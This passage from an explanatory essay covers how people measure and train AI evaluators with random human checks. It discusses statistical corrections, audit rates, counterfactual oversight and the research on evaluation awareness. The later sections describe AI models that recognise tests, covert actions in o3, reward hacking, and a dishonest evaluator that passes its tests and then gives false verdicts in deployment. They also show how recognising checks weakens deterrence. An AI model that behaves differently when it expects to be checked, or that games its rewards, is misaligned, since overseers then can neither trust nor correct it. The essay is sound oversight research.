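These corrections estimate how people would have judged every item. If people make mistakes, the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct for those too. In the example, people would fail 26% of the items. If they catch 90% of bad items and wrongly fail 5% of good ones, the true share of bad items is (26 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 24.7%.

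The correction can be much larger. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study had a detection rate of about 38% and a false-alarm rate of about 18%. With checkers like these, the same 26% would mean that 40% of the items are bad, and the standard error would grow from 1.7 points to more than 8. Someone also has to measure how often the checkers are wrong, for instance by giving them items with known answers or having specialists re-judge some of their verdicts.

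People who see the evaluator's verdict first may adopt it, as some participants in the earlier experiments did. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a human expert checked an evaluator's fact-checks of an encyclopedia that GPT-5-mini had written. The expert saw each verdict and said whether it was right, agreeing with 88 to 94% of the verdicts that claims were supported or lacked enough evidence. An expert who had to judge the claims without seeing the verdicts might have agreed less often.

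The larger of its two samples contained 33 supported claims, 33 refuted ones and 33 without enough evidence. In the encyclopedia as a whole, about 68% of claims were supported and only about 1% refuted. Correcting the overall figures requires weighting each group by its real share. Otherwise, mistakes about refuted claims, which hardly affect the total, would count as much as mistakes about supported ones.

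### Reusing old checks

Human checks are expensive, so a team would like to use the same ones for several AI systems. Prediction-powered inference needs new checks for each system. The Rogan–Gladen formula can reuse old ones even if a new system produces more bad items, as long as d and f stay the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the formula's estimates stay unbiased in this situation, while those of prediction-powered inference do not.

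They also asked when it is better to drop the evaluator and spend the whole budget on human checks. An evaluator that is equally accurate on good and bad items has to be right at least 85% of the time to be worth using with this formula, even if its verdicts are free and unlimited. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven evaluators they tested was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

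The assumption that d and f stay the same can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used one AI model to mark two others, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the evaluator distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen (d − f = 0.38) than for Gemma (d − f = 0.09).

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
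|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's own marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same d and f for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate d and f | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate checks | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates gave a worse result than not correcting, because the formula divides by d − f, which magnifies any error in the rates when d − f is small. Separate checks with PPI++ gave the correct direction, but the interval still did not contain the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting d − f for each system and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between systems. Many teams would discover these problems only by checking each system's output separately, which uses up much of the saving from reuse.

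### Checking the final verdict or every layer

AI evaluators can also work in layers. Suppose the first layer picks out the claims in a report, the second compares each with its source, and the third gives an overall verdict. If each layer makes a mistake in 5% of cases, independently of the others, and any mistake makes the final verdict wrong, then the final verdict is wrong 14.3% of the time (1 − 0.95³). In Williamson's terms, 5% is the control loss at each step and 14.3% is the total loss.

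People who re-judge 600 final verdicts can estimate the 14.3% error rate with a standard error of 1.4 points. The standard error would be the same if that error rate had built up over ten layers, because measurement, unlike deterrence, does not have to pass down from layer to layer. But the 600 checks do not show which layer caused the errors.

If people check 200 verdicts at each layer instead, they learn each layer's error rate with a standard error of 1.5 points. They can multiply the layers' accuracy rates to estimate overall accuracy, but that estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points and is wrong if one layer corrects or repeats another's mistakes. Re-judging 600 final verdicts and tracing only the wrong ones back through the layers takes fewer checks than re-judging 600 verdicts at every layer. With about 86 wrong verdicts and three layers, the tracing adds at most 260 checks. Tracing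 misses mistakes that a later layer corrected.

Real layers do go wrong in different ways. The pipeline in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) used AI evaluators at three stages, and people checked each stage separately. At the first, they re-judged 57 answers and found that the evaluator was too strict, wrongly rejecting eight and wrongly accepting one. At the second, they agreed with the evaluator on 70% of 30 items, but with so few items the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. At the third, they scored 30 pairs of reasoning traces, and their average scores were close to the evaluator's, though averages can match even when individual scores do not.

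Sometimes the error occurs between two layers. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), an AI evaluator judged a small model's answers to trivia questions, and a program recorded the verdicts. The first results showed 190 correct answers, ten retracted answers and no incorrect ones. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read some wrong answers themselves. The program had searched each verdict for the word "correct", which is also part of "incorrect", so it counted every wrong answer as right. Checking only the model or only the evaluator would have missed this.

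Adding another evaluator helps less if it makes the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three large language models 84 cases that another automatic evaluator had gotten wrong with high confidence. Of their 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with about 121 expected if their mistakes had been independent. If a first evaluator misses 20% of bad items and a second repeats 87% of those misses, 17% of bad items still get through. If the second also had a 20% miss rate but its mistakes were independent, 4% would get through. The sample probably overstates the problem, since it contains only confident errors, and on most of the datasets the human raters were rarely unanimous about these cases.

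The two evaluators in *SciIntBench* also agreed with each other more often (on 96.3% of the responses that both judged) than with people (about 91%). If their disagreements with people had been independent, they would have agreed with each other at most about 84% of the time. A team that measured these evaluators only against each other would therefore have overestimated their accuracy.

In longer processes, final results reveal little about the early steps, because evidence about an early mistake fades with each later step (Emadi, 2026, *The Critical Horizon*). In one example, a chip factory has 50 stages, and 85% of the evidence about an earlier stage survives each later one. Final tests on 10,000 wafers can then trace a fault back about 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one check along the way. Doubling the number of wafers adds only about four stages. If 90% of the evidence survives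 each stage, the tests can trace a fault back 72 stages, so no earlier check is needed. Emadi finds that checks should be evenly spaced if every stage loses evidence at the same rate, and that a longer process needs almost proportionally more of them.

### Measuring and deterring

Random checks can measure an evaluator without any penalty and without the evaluator knowing about them. Deterrence depends on the chance that a given verdict is checked, and 400 checks would make that chance 4% among 10,000 verdicts and 0.004% among ten million. Even with perfect checkers, the penalty would have to be at least 25 times the gain from cheating in the first case and 25,000 times in the second. Measurement and deterrence can also call for different schedules, as they do for restaurant inspections.

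Checks made for measurement can also deter, however. In the model in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026), an inspector who stops checking whenever recent results look good does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data, because she then cannot see when conditions get worse. If she keeps checking to stay informed, offenders know it and offend less, as long as they cannot see her data.

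Human checks can measure an evaluator only if it behaves the same way on checked and unchecked items. If people draw the sample at random after the verdicts are in, and the evaluator could not predict the draw, the checked verdicts should resemble the rest apart from chance. Old checks may not represent the evaluator's current verdicts after a company updates it or gives it a new kind of work. The sample may also be unrepresentative if the evaluator can recognize the items that people will check, perhaps because they come from a familiar test set. As with the American air monitors, the sample would then measure only how the evaluator behaves when it expects a check.

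A team can partly test whether an evaluator treats checked items differently by comparing its pass rates on checked and unchecked items. If it passes 80% of unchecked items, it should pass between about 76% and 84% of 400 randomly chosen items that people check. A pass rate of 74% on the checked items would suggest that it does treat them differently. The test would miss an evaluator that judged the checked items more carefully but passed the same share of both groups, because there are no human verdicts on the unchecked items to compare with the evaluator's.

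## Random human checks for training AI evaluators

An assembler tightens wheels because he could lose his pay. An AI evaluator has no pay to lose, but when people find that one of its verdicts is wrong, its developers can adjust it to give fewer such verdicts, and this adjustment replaces the penalty. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs, then changes the model slightly to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely.

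*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning about crime to this process. It uses "incentivized" in a narrow sense, to mean that training makes a behavior more probable, whether or not the model ever reasons about rewards.

### Weighting rare checks

Suppose people check each verdict with probability p, and checking a particular verdict would produce a correction X. Developers can upweight the corrections from checked verdicts by multiplying them by 1/p, which is 100 when p is 1%, and make no correction for the others. The average correction for that verdict is then p × X/p = X, the same as if people had checked every verdict.

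The average is right, but individual corrections vary much more. The average of the squared correction is p × (X/p)² = X²/p, so its variance is

(average of X²)/p − (average of X)²,

which for small p is about 1/p times the variance with full checking. Suppose an evaluator makes 10,000 verdicts a day and 5% are wrong, and let X be 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The variance per verdict is 0.0475 if people check everything and 5.0 if they check 1%, about 105 times as much. The table shows how this affects the day's total correction, which should average 500.

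| Check probability | Weight | Checks a day | Errors found, on average | Typical deviation from 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10,000 | 500 | 4% |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 14% |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 141% |

In the last row, on 60% of days people find no errors, so the evaluator gets no correction. On the other days, the correction is at least 1,000, twice what it should be.

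The noise depends on the number of checks, whatever the weight. If the evaluator gave 100,000 verdicts a day and people checked 0.1% of them, the weight would be 1,000, but the typical deviation would still be 45% because people would again make 100 checks. In Becker's argument, a fine a hundred times larger can replace 99 of every 100 checks because everyone who might be caught takes the fine into account. A weight a hundred times larger can't replace checks this way, because it only magnifies the few errors that people happened to find.

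If p is the same for every verdict, the weight only changes the size of the training step. Developers could take steps a hundredth as large to smooth out the noise, but this cancels the weight and slows learning. They could also have the evaluator judge each checked item many times and score every attempt against the one human verdict. But Emadi shows that when the outcomes of repeated attempts have a correlation of ρ, any number of them is worth at most 1/ρ independent attempts. If ρ is 0.2, the limit is five.

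Rare checks may still improve the evaluator more than the table suggests, because a correction also changes its verdicts on similar items that nobody checked. If most of its errors come from one misunderstanding, such as treating long answers as better, a few dozen checks might remove it, but if the errors have hundreds of unrelated causes, each cause needs its own checks.

### Choosing which verdicts to check

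The weight matters when some verdicts are more likely to be checked than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 verdicts concern long documents, and 300 of these are wrong, compared with 200 of the other 9,000. If people can make 100 checks, they can keep the noise low by checking each kind of verdict at a rate roughly proportional to the square root of its error rate, which means about 30 checks on long documents and 70 on the rest.

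| Checks on long documents | Checks on the rest | Largest weight | Average correction | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 500 | 223 |
| 30 | 70 | 129 | 500 | 189 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 500 | 428 |
| 90 | 10 | Capped at 100 | 322 | 74 |

The second plan is as precise as 140 checks spread evenly. The third puts nearly all the checks where most of the errors are, but does much worse than spreading them evenly, because an error found among the other verdicts gets a weight of 900.

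Capping the weight at 100 removes most of this noise, but errors outside the long documents then count for only a ninth of what they should. Unlike the noise, this bias does not average out over many days of training. A cap is therefore a reasonable protection against a rare extreme update, but a poor substitute for checking routine verdicts more often. No weight can correct errors in a kind of verdict that people never check.

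Developers can also reduce the noise with prediction-powered inference, which scores every verdict automatically and uses human checks only to correct the scores. If the automatic score is wrong on 200 of the 10,000 verdicts, the weight of 100 applies only to corrections of those 200. The typical deviation then falls from 223 to 141. Without the automatic scores, that reduction would take 250 checks.

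### Experiments that varied the check rate

Two experiments from 2026 changed how often checks occurred during training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to please a reward model, a program that scores answers roughly as people would. Such training tends to raise the score faster than it improves the answers. In some runs, they therefore audited a random share of answers, replacing the score with that of two larger and more reliable reward models. They also fined audited answers whose original score was much too high. The fine was 50 when the chance of an audit was 2%, 20 when it was 5%, and 5 when it was 20%, so the expected fine was always 1.

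All three schemes had the same expected fine, but those with more frequent audits and lighter fines worked better. Two AI judges compared the trained model's answers with its answers from before this training. They preferred the new answers 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% with the rare heavy fine, about 71% with the middle one and 71.4% with the frequent light one. Each tenfold rise in the audit rate added about 4 percentage points.

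Wang and colleagues attribute part of this difference to noise. The strongest single push against an answer was 28.7 with the rare heavy fine, 7.5 with the frequent light one and 1.3 without audits, so a few fined answers dominated the updates. The rare fine did reduce score inflation. The share of the score gain not explained by better answers fell from 41% to 20%, but the answers hardly improved.

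They also tried auditing answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. Per audit, this worked about as well as random selection. But the disagreements grew during training, so they audited 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, though the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

In the other experiment, from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a small model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. An automatic check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer that would pass it. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited a random share of the passing answers and used the results to push the model away from wrong ones.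 The share of correct answers was 97.2% when they audited every passing answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

They also prove that without audits, the training record cannot show which passing answers are wrong. An automatic check produces the same record whether or not the answers it passes are correct, so running it more cannot help.

The digit task suits sparse audits because it has essentially one way to cheat, so every audit that catches cheating corrects the same behavior. But the lowest audit rate tested was 25%, far above the share of verdicts that people could check in a large system. Wang and colleagues went down to 2% and found almost no improvement in the answers. Neither experiment trained an AI evaluator or used human checkers, and all the trained models were tiny by current standards.

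Agarwal and colleagues let training determine the audit rate instead of setting it themselves. One model wrote programs, another decided whether to flag them, and both learned from rewards. In their simplified version of this game, neither side gains by changing its strategy if the audit rate equals the writer's gain from cheating divided by the gap between its reward and its punishment, which is b/F, as in the inspection game. But models that learn gradually do not in general settle at that point, so a controller kept adjusting the rewards during training. Compared with the best alternative, the trained pair made 52% fewer false claims that a program worked, but the experiment does not show what effect a given audit rate has.

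### Foresight and feedback

Deterrence works before any check takes place. If the bicycle owner announces a $10,000 fine, every assembler can start tightening wheels that afternoon, before she has tested any. An evaluator that learns only from feedback does not change until people have checked some of its verdicts and its developers have updated it, so announcing more checks or a larger weight has no effect on it.

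The two also differ when checks stop. An assembler who hears that nobody is checking any more has no reason to keep tightening wheels, but training has already changed the evaluator, so it keeps judging the same way until its developers update it again or its work changes.

Checks have to be unpredictable in both cases, but for different reasons. The owner hides her schedule so that assemblers have to be careful all the time. Developers need a random sample because training corrects mistakes only on the kinds of items that people check. If people always check short documents, the evaluator can improve on those and stay bad at long ones without any intention to cheat.

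### Acting as though overseen

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to get the effect of constant supervision from very few checks. Each time a system needs a human decision, there is a very small chance, such as 0.001%, that it asks a person. Otherwise, it predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction.

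In a system that makes ten million judgments a day, people would review about 100. They could spend hours on each, since the system can act without waiting for their answer. Christiano imagines one person overseeing a warehouse of thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day. An AI evaluator built this way would give its prediction of a careful person's verdict.

If the system learned only from those 100 answers, each would carry a weight of 100,000 and the noise would be enormous. Christiano's plan avoids this because a capable system can draw on everything else it knows about people. For example, it can predict that someone who asks movers to be careful with a box will object to a plan that involves dropping it, without needing an example of a dropped box. For weaker systems, he accepts that regular consultation may be the only way to learn what people want.

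The proposal rests on several assumptions:

- The system can predict human judgments well.
- It cannot predict which way the coin will land.
- The people it asks give good answers when they have time to think.
- It does not try to cut them out. Christiano notes that every form of oversight needs the system to go along with it.

The third assumption is doubtful for work that people judge badly. In the experiments on checking AI answers, an evaluator that predicted the participants perfectly would have accepted many wrong answers.

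In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also on Arbital, Christiano connects the idea to ordinary machine learning. Developers usually collect training examples before they put a system to work, and the cases it then handles may differ from those examples. He suggests that they keep training the system while it works, using decisions picked at random after it has made them. As long as the system cannot predict which decisions will be picked, the ones people check cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that does well on the checked decisions must also do well on the others. He expects cheaper methods to be enough in most cases.

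This guarantee covers only typical behavior, because a small sample can easily miss a rare failure. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a later post about the same method, describes a deeper problem. Training might produce a system that aims at something other than matching the human answer. Such a system could give the same answers as an honest one in every training example, so those answers would not distinguish the two.

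### Models that can recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real interaction. Random guessing scores 0.5, and always telling the two apart scores 1.

According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Needham and colleagues tested in 2025 how well nine leading models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI systems carrying out tasks with tools. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models recognize tests better as they get larger, in a mathematically predictable way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity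 of all six models it examined differed enough between tests and real use for a simple classifier to score above 0.7.

These figures measure what models can distinguish when researchers ask them or look inside them, not how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. *EvalDetectBench* leaves out that tendency because methods for measuring it are still immature, and finds that even ability scores depend on how researchers word the question and which model wrote the transcripts. AI companies publish their own figures but use different measures, so no single rate describes how common the behavior is.

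A joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, came closest to measuring its effect. In September 2025, they reported that training OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, cut the rate of these actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

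### Whether foresight would help

A model that thinks ahead about checks is more like an assembler than a model that only learns from feedback is, so penalties might deter it as Becker expected. Saunders proposes using this foresight in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. His example is an AI system that writes essays using a library too large for the checker to search for copied passages. If the checker reads a random 1% of the books, the penalty for a copied passage should be more than 100 times what the system gains by copying. This is the 1/p rule, but here the system can respond to the penalty before anyone catches it.

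Saunders assumes that the system understands how the rewards work. He warns that if it is unsure which essays the checker would condemn, it might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because an essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble some existing book by accident. Careful assemblers who face wrongful fines have a similar reason to avoid useful work.

A model might also care about whether people deploy it. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies an AI system whose goals may differ from its owner's. The owner cannot punish the system but can decide not to deploy it. She gives it several tests that look exactly like the real task and erases its memory after each one. The system knows how the arrangement works but cannot tell whether the current task is real.

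Suppose a dishonest evaluator gains 3 from one false verdict in real use, loses 1 from an honest one, and gets 0 if its owner never deploys it. The owner deploys it only if it gives honest verdicts in all N tests. The evaluator cannot tell tests from real use, so it has to be honest with the same probability, γ, in every task. Its average payoff is γ^N × (3 − 4γ), which is highest when γ is 0.75 × N/(N + 1).

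| Tests | Chance of an honest verdict each time | Chance that it passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 13% |
| 9 | 68% | 3% |

More tests keep out more dishonest evaluators and make the few that get through more honest. The chance of an honest verdict can't exceed 75% in this example, because beyond that the evaluator would rather not be deployed. A dishonest evaluator that could always recognize a test would pass every one and then give false verdicts in real use. Chen and colleagues find that when systems get imperfect hints about which task is real, the owner can still screen out dishonest ones with enough tests, provided she commits to her plan in advance.

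Calvo and Wellisz's result depends on checks being unpredictable, and the same foresight could make them predictable. Suppose people check 1% of verdicts, and a model marks 80% of the checked items and 20% of the others as likely to be checked, which is an AUROC of 0.8. The 79% of items that it does not mark have only a 0.25% chance of being checked. To deter cheating on those, the penalty has to be 400 times the gain instead of 100 times.

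But the published scores mostly measure how well models distinguish test material from real use. If people randomly sample an evaluator's finished verdicts on real work, as Christiano suggests, a checked item looks like any other. The scores are therefore a stronger argument against relying on special test sets than against random checks. A model might still guess whether anyone is checking, for example after its developers have stopped training it.

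Deterrence would also depend on what the model believes about the check rate, as it does for assemblers. A bicycle firm with 125 assemblers can survive one who wrongly thinks that nobody checks. If a single model gives ten million verdicts a day, the same mistake could affect all of them. A model trained by feedback alone doesn't have this weakness, since it holds no belief about checks.

The 2026 experiments do not show how strong such deterrence would be, because the audits affected the models only through their rewards. Researchers could measure it by telling some copies of a model that people check 1% of their verdicts and telling others 20%, while checking both groups equally often. Any difference in accuracy would then come from how often the copies expected to be checked.
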